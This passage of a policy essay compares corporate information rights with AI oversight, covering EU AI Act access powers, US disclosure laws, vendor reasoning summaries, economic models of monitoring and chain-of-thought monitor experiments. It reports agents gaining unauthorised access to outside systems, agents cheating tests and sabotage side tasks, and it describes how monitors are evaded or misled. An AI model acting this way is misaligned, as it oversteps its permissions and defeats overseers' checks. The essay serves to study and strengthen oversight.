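On paper, this is close to the white-box and outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend for auditors. But the Commission had not used it against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December, and may struggle to use it often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

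### High-risk systems

*Article 74* requires developers of high-risk systems to give national market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where this is relevant and necessary to the authorities' work. The authorities can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity, and only after tests and checks based on the documents and data have proved insufficient or been exhausted.

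For a system that ranks job applicants, for example, it is sensible to examine the data first, because an unrepresentative dataset can explain an unfair result. Data is less useful for understanding why an agent took a particular action. For that, an investigator needs the agent's action log and, if possible, its reasoning.

Article 74 will have little practical effect for some time. The EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). National preparations are also late. A European Parliament briefing found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (cited in Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

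### American rules on disclosure and audit

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but gives the state no power of its own to inspect a model. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these too narrowly to cover the Hugging Face breach. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from published documents, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

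That duty to keep records concerns the company's own documents. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A developer could therefore file an accurate report on time after deleting the agent's logs under a routine policy. Nobody outside the company could then check the report against the logs.

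Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill, adds that the law also has rules on accessing, keeping and publishing the audit results. The audit is a form of access as well as disclosure, because an auditor can see material that the public cannot. Its value will depend on whether the auditor can choose what to examine or must work from what the developer supplies.

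Two other states have so far focused on auditors. California's SB 813 instructs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405 bans anyone not on a state register from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. These measures may improve audits, but a licence does not entitle an auditor to enter a developer's offices.

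A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

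Developers may decline to join a voluntary framework, but the June episode gave them a strong reason to cooperate. Officials can thus obtain access without a clear right to it. The arrangement is also hard for outsiders to assess, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

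### What vendors show their business customers

A business that deploys a model is responsible for what the model does in its product and may run its own monitor. The business usually accesses the model through the vendor's API, so the vendor's design choices determine how much of the model's reasoning the monitor can read.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude 5 and later models reason by default, but customers don't see the reasoning. They can change a setting to receive a summary of it. In its earlier documentation for Claude 4, Anthropic said that it summarised the reasoning to prevent misuse and that the summary kept the key ideas. Customers paid for the full reasoning, so the number of tokens (small units of text) on the bill did not match the number they could see. They could tell from this that some of the reasoning was missing, but not whether the missing part was important.

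OpenAI similarly provides summaries of a model's reasoning but withholds the raw reasoning, according to an April 2026 copy of its developer guide. A customer can also receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back later so the model can continue where it stopped. The customer may therefore store reasoning that it cannot read.

Even the summary may be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complained that the 2025 model o3 sometimes returned no summary. A reply said this was expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools, and announced a better process for GPT-5. Agents depend on tools, so the omissions would have affected the customers with the most need to monitor. The reply added that organisations had to verify themselves with OpenAI before receiving summaries.

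Customers can see more if they choose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Users in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, note that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss makes its full reasoning available. A business that runs such a model on its own computers can also examine the activations, and no vendor can later withdraw that access.

| Product | Reasoning that a customer can read |
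|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later, through Anthropic's API | Nothing by default; a summary on request |
| OpenAI's closed reasoning models | A summary on request, for models that support it |
| gpt-oss | Raw text |

With a closed model, the developer's monitor can read the raw chain of thought, while the customer's monitor reads a summary or nothing. A customer relying on a summary must trust both the model that wrote the reasoning and the developer's method of shortening it. Customers can check actions more easily. If an agent works in the customer's own databases and e-mail accounts, those systems can keep independent logs of what it did. A customer that cannot obtain the reasoning should at least secure these logs.

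Customers could try to negotiate for more by contract, as outside assessors already do. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that the issue is larger than any one product, because a company that hides the full reasoning is deciding whether the people who depend on AI, and the auditors who evaluate it after release, can understand it. Vendors have a case for withholding the reasoning from the public, since it could help someone misuse a model or copy its abilities. That case is weaker for a vetted auditor who has promised to keep the reasoning secret.

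### Keeping the reasoning readable

All these rights cover only information that exists, so after an incident no court can order a developer to produce reasoning that the model never wrote down. The Commission can demand the same access as a developer's employees, but if the employees cannot follow a model's reasoning, the Commission will not be able to follow it either. Company law deals with a similar problem by requiring companies to keep books. A company with bad books can start keeping good ones, but the readability of a model's reasoning depends on how the developer designed and trained it.

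A right to read a system's reasoning is useless unless someone has a duty to keep that reasoning readable. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the EU AI Act creates that duty. The Act also decides which models face its strictest rules partly by whether the computing power used in training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that this threshold does not account for what happens when a model runs. A developer could switch to a design with unreadable reasoning without changing its training compute.

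Developers may have a commercial motive to build models whose reasoning overseers cannot read. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo warn that models that do not reason in human language might perform about as well at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable designs, but each may fear losing business to a competitor that does not. Which remedy could work depends partly on what they call the monitorability tax, the developer's cost of staying readable compared with the benefit to society. A voluntary agreement between companies may be enough if the tax is small, but a large tax would give companies more reason to break their promises, which strengthens the case for domestic law or an international agreement.

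Whatever the tax turns out to be, Delaney and his co-authors recommend that developers test how monitorable their models are and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. They also recommend that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor new kinds of model in case the effort to preserve existing designs fails. Published test results would be more credible if an overseer could repeat the tests, which the Commission could do under Article 92.

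Verification will be hardest when the overseer has the least reason to trust the deployer. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern models while they run, including chain-of-thought monitorability, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But that readiness assumes the deployer cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a powerful state. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty, but a minor one for a domestic duty on companies, which a regulator can inspect and fine.

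In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that cannot be monitored undermines legal accountability, and that developers should not gain capability at the expense of scrutability. They start from the 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained unauthorised access to outside systems. They describe the Hugging Face breach as a conspiracy and write of AI turning "guilty".

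A record of actions may not be enough for a court. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, which courts often work out from e-mails and testimony. An action log can prove that an agent entered another company's system, but it may not show whether the agent mistook the system for part of its test or understood that it had no permission. The agent's chain of thought might show this, but it may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning, and a judge would have to treat it as evidence rather than as a confession.

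The defendant would be a company and not the model, but the model's reasoning would still matter because it could show that the company's monitor was given a warning and missed it. This also gives developers an incentive not to preserve the reasoning, just as companies resist giving stockholders records that may later support a lawsuit. A duty to keep the reasoning readable would therefore need to come with a duty to retain it.

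Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that existing corporate forms cannot protect safety commitments from commercial pressure. He cites OpenAI's governance crisis of 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. He proposes that Delaware create an "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", modelled on the German system, with a management board and a separate technical oversight board. An AI system would have to pass gates during its development.

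The gates could work as information rights, because a board that must approve the next stage can refuse until it receives the test results it wants, without going to court. But a second board is not automatically well informed, as the example of the chairman who relied on chats at the bakery shows. The technical board would also need regular reports, a right to inspect models and logs, and staff who could interpret them. Without those, it would have to judge each gate on the management board's presentation.

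### Secrecy, security, privacy and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to guard their code and training methods. The EU mostly addresses this concern by restricting who may see the material. Before the Commission appoints an independent expert, it must examine the expert's security arrangements and any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and a developer can object to an expert who is not independent. If one company's documents become evidence in a case against another, normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read them in full. German supervisory boards see company secrets on similar terms.

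The weights need stronger protection, because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer could give overseers the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues propose, or let them work on its premises. Either arrangement makes theft harder but leaves the developer in control of the working conditions, as in the Hugging Face investigation. The EU rule against constraints that materially impede an evaluation helps limit that control.

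The EU's power to have logs disabled would keep an evaluator's test questions from the developer, but those logs would also help the developer notice if somebody were misusing the evaluator's account. A sensible compromise would be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only if a theft is suspected.

Privacy is a stronger objection to continuous monitoring than to most audits. Users tell AI models about their health, finances and legal troubles, and Ansari notes that checking individual queries affects their privacy in a way that checking a training run does not. But overseers can learn a good deal from tests they run themselves, and can read only the few real conversations that a monitor has flagged. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold records of a developer's internal tests, such as those that led to the Hugging Face breach, because the agents in those tests were not serving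 customers.

Access is expensive for both sides. Developers must pay staff to support evaluators and may also incur the monitorability tax. Regulators need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Tiered access can limit the expense. Under Article 74, for example, an authority must turn to documents and tests before source code. But an understaffed overseer may never get beyond the first tier. An open letter that Uuk summarises makes this complaint about the AI Act, arguing that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

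### The six questions applied to AI

The table covers the EU powers, SB 53, the federal framework and the position of a business that uses a closed model.

| Holder | What does it cover? | When? | Through the overseen party? | Grounds for refusal | Can the holder check the answer? | Refusal or falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, requests (Article 91) | Required documentation; other information needed to judge compliance | On request | Yes | None listed | Yes, through an evaluation | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
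| European Commission, evaluations (Article 92) | The model, potentially including weights, code and hosting infrastructure | If documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Partly; the developer opens access, and the evaluators run the tests | None listed, but access must suit the purpose | Yes, with its own tests and experts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| EU market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Documentation and datasets of high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | On request, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Yes | Request not relevant or necessary; for code, other checks not exhausted | Yes, by testing | Fines |
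| State of California (SB 53) | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and critical incidents | On publication or after an incident | Yes | Published documents may omit trade secrets and security details | Rarely; SB 53 gives no power to inspect | Civil penalty |
| US government (voluntary framework) | The most capable models | Up to 30 days before release | Yes | Any, since taking part is voluntary | Possibly, by testing the model | No formal penalty, but the government has used export controls |
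| Business customer | Outputs, its own action logs and at most a reasoning summary | Continuously | The summary, yes; logs on its own systems, no | Whatever the vendor's product and contract allow | Only against its own logs | Contract claim, or a change of vendor |

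## What theory says about how information gives an overseer power

A supervisory board can refuse to approve a transaction, and the European Commission can keep an AI model off the market. Neither can use its power well without knowing what it is deciding about. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models, whose results are exact but depend on simplifying assumptions. Some of these assumptions fit company boards better, and others fit AI models better.

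### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An overseer who has the right to decide but lacks information will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate holds the real authority.

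In their model, an overseer and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be very damaging, so an overseer who knows nothing will not pick a project blindly. The overseer learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed overseer chooses the best project, which is worth B to the overseer. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite, which is worth αB to the overseer on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two parties' interests coincide. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The overseer can therefore expect

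E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed.

Suppose that B is 100, α is 0.5 and e is 0.8. With the same legal right to decide in each case, an overseer can expect 40 before costs if it never investigates, 70 if it is informed half the time, and 100 if it is always informed.

Here it is rational for an uninformed overseer to approve a project because even a self-serving one is, on average, better than none. Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption in a footnote. If some proposals would harm the overseer, and the subordinate can prove that a given project is not one of them, the overseer can withhold approval until the subordinate provides that proof. A right of approval then works as a right to information, as Carter's proposed gates on AI development would. But this works only with what the paper calls hard information, meaning facts that the recipient can verify,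 because a subordinate without such facts can respond to a refusal only with more assurances.

Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, because they make it harder for the overseer to investigate. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands. A monitor that has seconds to approve an AI agent's next step is in much the same position if stopping the agent is very disruptive. Otherwise, the monitor can block anything it cannot interpret, though some work will be lost.

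In this model, subordinates under close oversight put less effort into finding good projects because they expect to be overruled. Effort is not a personal burden to an AI system, so there is little reason to expect it to work less hard merely because a monitor might block the result.

### What more information is worth to an ideal monitor

An ideal monitor never does worse with more information, because it can always ignore the addition. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also prove a limit on how much better it can do when it reads a model's activations as well as its chain of thought. The result uses these symbols:

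- X is the prompt that the model receives.
- Z_T is the text of its chain of thought.
- Z_L is its activations.
- Y is the property that the monitor is trying to detect, such as whether the model's code cheats on a test.
- Acc(T) is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees X and Z_T.
- Acc(T, L) is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees X, Z_T and Z_L.

Accuracy means the share of cases in which the monitor's best guess about Y is correct. An ideal monitor knows the true probability of Y given everything it sees. The bound is

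0 ≤ Acc(T, L) − Acc(T) ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T))

The term I(Y; Z_L | X, Z_T), called conditional mutual information, measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about Y, on average, for a monitor that already has the prompt and the chain of thought. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

The left-hand side holds because a monitor can ignore extra information. For any given prompt and chain of thought, the monitor without activations must make a single guess. The monitor with activations can make the same guess every time, or change it only when the activations make another answer more likely. For the right-hand side, the proof first shows that the gain in accuracy is at most the amount by which the activations shift the monitor's probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the average shift.

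If the chain of thought already reveals everything in the activations that bears on Y, the mutual information is zero and the activations add nothing. At 0.005 nats, they can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, and at 0.02 nats, at most 20. At 0.5 nats or more, the limit is 100 points, which is no constraint. The mutual information does not seem to be zero in practice, since *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites studies that recovered more signal from activations than from the text.

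The bound compares the text alone with the text plus activations, so it does not show that activations alone would do better than the text. Anwar and colleagues define Y as a property of the model's output, but the proof does not require this. The inequality would also hold for a property such as intent, if anyone could define it precisely enough.

A monitor needs much more information for high accuracy than for moderate accuracy. The paper calculates that when misconduct is as likely as not, the chain of thought must supply at least 0.119 bits for a monitor to be right 70% of the time. The minimum rises to 0.531 bits for 90% accuracy and 0.919 bits for 99%, close to the one bit needed for certainty.

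### Why a real monitor can still fail

A real monitor does not know the true probabilities, so it may fail even when it has the evidence it needs. Anwar and colleagues trace this failure to two errors. An *information gap* arises when the monitor misreads what the agent's reasoning implies about its next action. *Elicitation error* arises when the monitor predicts the action correctly but misjudges whether it has the property being checked for. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where ε measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones and is no larger than the two errors combined.

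For current models, they expect elicitation error to be the larger problem, because these models have only a limited ability to hide meaning in innocent-looking text. They point to monitors that accepted misleading justifications and to others that followed instructions planted in the material under review. Directors also make both kinds of error. They may not understand a complicated financial contract, or may understand it but not realise that it is illegal.

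A real monitor can do worse with more information, since the new material may be harder to interpret than the old. It may also judge a program better from the reasoning that preceded it than from the finished code, because the reasoning can state openly what a reader would otherwise have to work out. An ideal monitor would learn at least as much from the code, since the property being judged belongs to the code.

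An overseer can remove the information gap by using a copy of the agent as the monitor, because the copy predicts exactly what the agent would do after a given piece of reasoning. But an overseer that suspects the agent of deception has little reason to trust the copy's verdict.

### A record that the system can falsify

Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and an overseer wants to judge one run. The agent can freely rewrite its own log and does so after every bad run. The log then looks clean whether the run was good or bad, so reading it leaves the overseer's estimate of the chance that the run was bad at 1%.

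Now suppose that another company's server keeps a record that the agent cannot alter. It flags 90% of bad runs and, by mistake, 1% of good ones. In 10,000 runs, the overseer can expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 flagged runs, 90 are bad, so a flag raises the estimate from 1% to about 48%. In symbols,

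P(bad | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

The absence of a flag lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two flag rates, which is 90 for the server's record and 1 for the falsified log. If a second record of the same quality also flagged the run, the estimate would rise to about 99%, provided the two records' errors were independent, whereas a copy of the first record would leave the estimate unchanged.

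A 48% chance of misconduct justifies an investigation but not a verdict, since slightly more than half of the flagged runs are good. When misconduct is this rare, a bound on a monitor's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a record is. A monitor that calls every run good is right 99% of the time. Even a flagged run is more likely to be good than bad, so an ideal monitor would still guess "good" every time, and the server's record would not improve its accuracy at all. Yet the record lets the overseer find 90% of the bad runs by investigating fewer than 2% of all runs.

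Few systems falsify everything. Suppose one in five bad runs leaves an honest trace in the agent's own log, and good runs never do. A trace then proves misconduct, but a clean log lowers the estimated chance of misconduct only from 1% to 0.8%. Similarly, an admission in a chain of thought or a management report is often strong evidence of misconduct, while silence is very weak evidence of innocence.

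### Auditing some reports and accepting the rest

Independent evidence usually costs money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which one party privately knows how much it has and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. If audits are not random, the best arrangement is to audit some reports and accept the others, based on what they say.

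For example, a borrower owes a lender 60. If the borrower reports earnings of 60 or more, the lender collects 60 without checking. If the report is lower, the lender audits and takes whatever earnings the audit finds, up to 60. A borrower who earned 100 gains nothing by reporting 70, because the payment is still 60, or by reporting 40, because the audit would find the true earnings. In general, a borrower with true earnings y and fixed debt R pays the smaller of y and R, and the lender audits only reports below R.

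The result assumes that an audit reveals the truth and that the lender is committed to carrying it out. Commitment is difficult because if borrowers always report honestly, every audit confirms the report, and the lender is tempted to skip audits to save money. Borrowers who expected this would start to lie. A legal duty to make enquiries, like that of a German supervisory board, helps make the commitment credible.

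Random audits can reduce the expense further. If lying gains the system G and brings a penalty F when an audit exposes it, auditing with probability p deters the lie if p × F is at least G. When G is 10 and F is 100, auditing one report in ten is enough.

An overseer should audit mainly the reports that a dishonest party would want to send. A borrower gains by understating earnings, but a manager usually gains by overstating them. A board that investigates only bad news therefore checks the wrong reports and gives managers a reason to hide bad news. For the same reason, an AI agent's overseer should probably verify claims of success before admissions of failure.

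Aghion and Tirole point out that in models of this type, everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating the tax authority. In such models, more checking always improves behaviour. They apply better to clear prohibitions than to business decisions, where the overseer may not know the right answer either.

Committing to audit AI agents is easy, because a developer can program an audit of every report of a certain kind. Deterring misconduct is harder. Kolt doubts that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. A regulator cannot fine a model. A developer can penalise it during training, but a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade that monitor, as Anwar and colleagues found in several experiments. Where audits cannot deter misconduct, they have to catch it,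 and auditing one report in ten will miss most of it. A regulator can fine the developer, though, and so can apply Townsend's reasoning to the developer's reports much as a lender would.

### Checking by asking questions

An overseer who cannot carry out an audit may still be able to ask questions. Computer scientists have worked out how much a checker with limited computing power can verify by questioning a more powerful party that may be lying. They call the checker the verifier and the other party the prover. The prover has no time limit, but the verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem.

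In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover questions, chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least two thirds, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above one third. Repeating the procedure can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

Suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they are the same, the shuffled version fits both equally well, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

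Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, established exactly how much this method can verify. He proved that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, is the same as PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier who can only read a written proof is limited to NP, a class within PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, and if they are right, a verifier who may ask questions can verify more than one who only reads. This was a surprise because results from 1987, listed in the university course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, had suggested that interactive proofs might be little stronger than written ones. A rapid series of discoveries overturned that view in November and December 1989.

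The power of questioning depends on randomness. If a prover could predict every question, it could write all the answers in advance, and the verifier would again be reading a written proof. An overseer that sends its questions a week ahead therefore gives up much of the benefit of asking. The Commission's power to stop developers from logging an evaluator's queries helps keep later questions unpredictable.

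The theorem covers only precise mathematical claims, not claims like "this company is well run" or "this model has no hidden aim". A board can question managers and look for contradictions, but some lies may not produce any. The theory applies more closely to AI when a model makes a claim with an exact meaning, such as that a program always gives the correct output.

In one variant of the theory, the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate once the questions begin. This variant also suits AI, because an overseer can put different questions to separate copies of a model and isolate them from one another. A British auditor can question employees separately but cannot stop them from discussing the questions with each other.

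### When a strict overseer learns less

The bound on activations treats the overseen system's behaviour as fixed. But people may change what they reveal when they know how an overseer will use it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) describes a chief executive who wants the board's advice but dislikes its interference. Telling the board more improves the advice but also helps the board overrule the chief executive. A more independent board intervenes more readily, so beyond a certain level of independence the chief executive stops sharing information.

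The chief executive shares it if

(V₀ − V₁) + p·V₁ ≥ p·b

Here V₀ is the uncertainty about the best project without informed advice, and V₁ is the uncertainty that remains with such advice. The term p is the extra probability that the board takes over the decision because it is better informed, and b is the value the chief executive places on staying in control. The left-hand side adds the benefit of better advice to the benefit of having an informed board if it takes over. The right-hand side is the expected loss of control. Greater board independence raises p, which makes sharing information less attractive whenever b is larger than V₁. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board.

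Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ too much from the boss's withholds information, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate's proposal.

The argument assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for information and cannot force disclosure. Adams and Ferreira justify the second assumption by noting that directors spend little time at the company and may not know what to demand. Information rights weaken both assumptions. A German supervisory board receives reports on a fixed schedule and can inspect the books itself. But a chief executive can answer every formal request and still not volunteer a fact nobody asked about. Scheduled reports, inspections and whistleblowing channels are more useful against such silence than a right to ask questions.

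The model gives a different result for companies with two boards. If one board advises and the other only monitors, the chief executive can get advice without informing the monitoring board. Making that board stricter then does no harm, because strictness does not affect how much the chief executive tells it. This result assumes that the advising board passes nothing to the monitoring board, whereas a German management board must report to the supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira also conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless boards get better access to information. Their theory is therefore an argument against making a board stricter while leaving it dependent on the chief executive for information, and a much weaker argument against giving it access to information. Data would be needed to show whether real boards behave as the model predicts.

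The effect requires a party that controls what the overseer sees, loses something when the overseer intervenes, and can anticipate the intervention. An AI developer dealing with a regulator meets all three conditions. For example, the Commission's compliance dialogues may give a developer useful guidance, but the developer has reason to be less candid if its answers could help open a case against it.

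An AI model only partly meets the conditions. It writes its own chain of thought, but it does not control a log on the developer's server and probably has little control over what a probe reads from its activations. A strict monitor could make the chain of thought less revealing if the developer uses the monitor's findings to penalise the model in training, or if the model has aims that the monitor would obstruct and can tell that the monitor is reading. If neither is true, there is no reason to expect a model to reveal less to a strict monitor than to a lenient one. Reading the chain of thought should therefore be much safer than also using what it contains to train the model.

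### When watching actions makes agents conform

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about an agent never harms an employer who can tie the agent's pay to it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) examines agents who work for their reputation instead, and finds that watching their actions as well as the consequences can harm the employer.

An acquisition can illustrate Prat's abstract numerical example. An executive must decide whether to buy another company, and half of such deals are good. Half of all executives are able, but nobody knows which, including the executives themselves. An able executive always recognises a good deal but recognises a bad one only half the time. The others have an even chance of being right about either kind of deal. A favourable judgement is therefore a sign of ability.

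Suppose executives follow their own judgement and the board sees both the decision and how the deal would have turned out. If an executive buys, the board puts the chance that the executive is able at 2/3 when the deal is good and 1/2 when it is bad. If the executive declines, the board puts that chance at zero when the deal is good and 1/2 when it is bad. Buying therefore looks better than declining if the deal is good and no worse if it is bad, so executives who think a deal is bad will buy anyway. Their decisions are then right only half the time, and the board learns nothing about their ability.

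Now suppose the board sees only whether the decision was right, not which decision it was. It puts the chance that an executive is able at 3/5 after a success and 2/5 after a failure. Executives do best by trying to be right, so they follow their own judgement and succeed 5/8 of the time. The board gets better decisions and also learns something about who is able.

This harm arises only when one choice is much better evidence of talent than the other. In the example, an able executive mistakes a bad deal for a good one with probability 1/2. If that probability is 1/4 or less, executives can follow their judgement even while the board watches. Prat also shows that the fear of a visible failure discourages conformity, so an overseer who can observe results reliably can safely watch more of the actions. Prat cites Sweden, where citizens have no right to information about a public decision until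 the government has implemented it.

A deployed AI model with fixed weights has no career to protect and normally gains nothing by appearing competent, so reading its action log should not make it conform to the overseer's expectations. But if evaluators reward steps that look competent during training, the model will learn to take the steps they expect, even when it could have found a better answer. This would do the most harm in work that depends on the model's own judgement, such as diagnosing an unusual illness. An overseer looking for forbidden acts does want the model to conform, although a model that behaves well only when observed is still dangerous.

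Prat's remedy of watching results instead of actions does not suit AI agents well. It assumes that the overseer sees the true result, but an agent can get a perfect score on a test by cheating, and the overseer may be able to find out how only from the agent's log or chain of thought. An action such as breaking into another company's server is also harmful even if the agent completes its task.

A developer could instead record the actions but keep them out of the scores that shape training. A company board would find it hard to keep a similar promise, because it always benefits from looking once an executive has acted. A developer can enforce the separation in software, but an outside overseer would need access to the training records to confirm that it had.

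## Experiments comparing monitors that see actions, reasoning or internal activity

More information can make a real monitor perform worse, though it would never harm an ideal one. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by showing the same behaviour to monitors that differ only in what they are allowed to read. One monitor might see an AI agent's actions, another its chain of thought, and another both.

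Researchers need to know which runs are bad to evaluate the monitors, so they usually create the misbehaviour themselves. They give the agent an ordinary main task and, in some runs, a harmful side task. The monitor is not told which runs include the side task and gives each run a suspicion score.

A monitor could catch every bad run by flagging everything, so researchers compare monitors at the same rate of false alarms. At a rate of 1%, for example, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1 in every 100 honest runs, and count the bad runs that score above that threshold. Some studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

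*Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Outside researchers need a developer's cooperation to run such comparisons on a closed model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared monitors that could see an agent's reasoning with monitors that could not in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR had access to a version of GPT-5 with visible reasoning, but OpenAI asked it to use only OpenAI's models to monitor those runs. METR therefore could not check whether another company's model would have caught more.

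### Actions, reasoning or both

Reading the chain of thought usually helps. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. When OpenAI introduced the study in December 2025, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it said that reading the reasoning can be "far more effective" than checking actions and outputs alone.

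More text is not always better, however. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, the research group Aether tested monitors on three sets of tasks: personal assistance, machine-learning engineering and short programming problems. It compared four arrangements:

- The monitor saw only the agent's actions.
- It saw only the chain of thought.
- It saw both.
- One model read both and picked out suspicious excerpts, and a second model judged the run from those excerpts and a description of the main task.

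Aether tested eight combinations of monitor and task set. The two-stage arrangement was best in seven of them, and showing the monitor everything was best in the other. Showing it only the actions was never best and was worst in five.

The two-stage monitor's largest gains came on the programming problems. With a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, in both stages, it caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage than the next-best arrangement, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The advantage grew to 31.5 points when the larger GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the extra cost was modest because GPT-4.1 read only the excerpts.

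Aether examined the transcripts to find out why full access had made monitoring worse. The agents often discussed the side task openly and sometimes quoted it. Monitors took this as a sign that the user had asked for the side task, even though they could see the user's full instructions. A model that saw only excerpts was usually better at noticing that the side task didn't match those instructions. Using excerpts worked less well on the personal-assistance tasks, where the model selecting them often accepted the agent's justification and left out the most suspicious passages.

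Unlike a vendor's reasoning summary, this kind of filtering lets the overseer's own model choose the excerpts, and the overseer can return to the full text if the choice looks wrong. Aether's results therefore give overseers a reason to filter what they read, but they don't justify developers withholding the full text.

The volume of reasoning also affected detection. Aether compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. On subtle sabotage, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 61.7% of cases from the version without extended reasoning and 20.0% from the version with it, whose transcripts were about ten times as long. The longer transcripts contained more evidence, but an unaided monitor often missed it. With good filtering, the reasoning models were easier to monitor.

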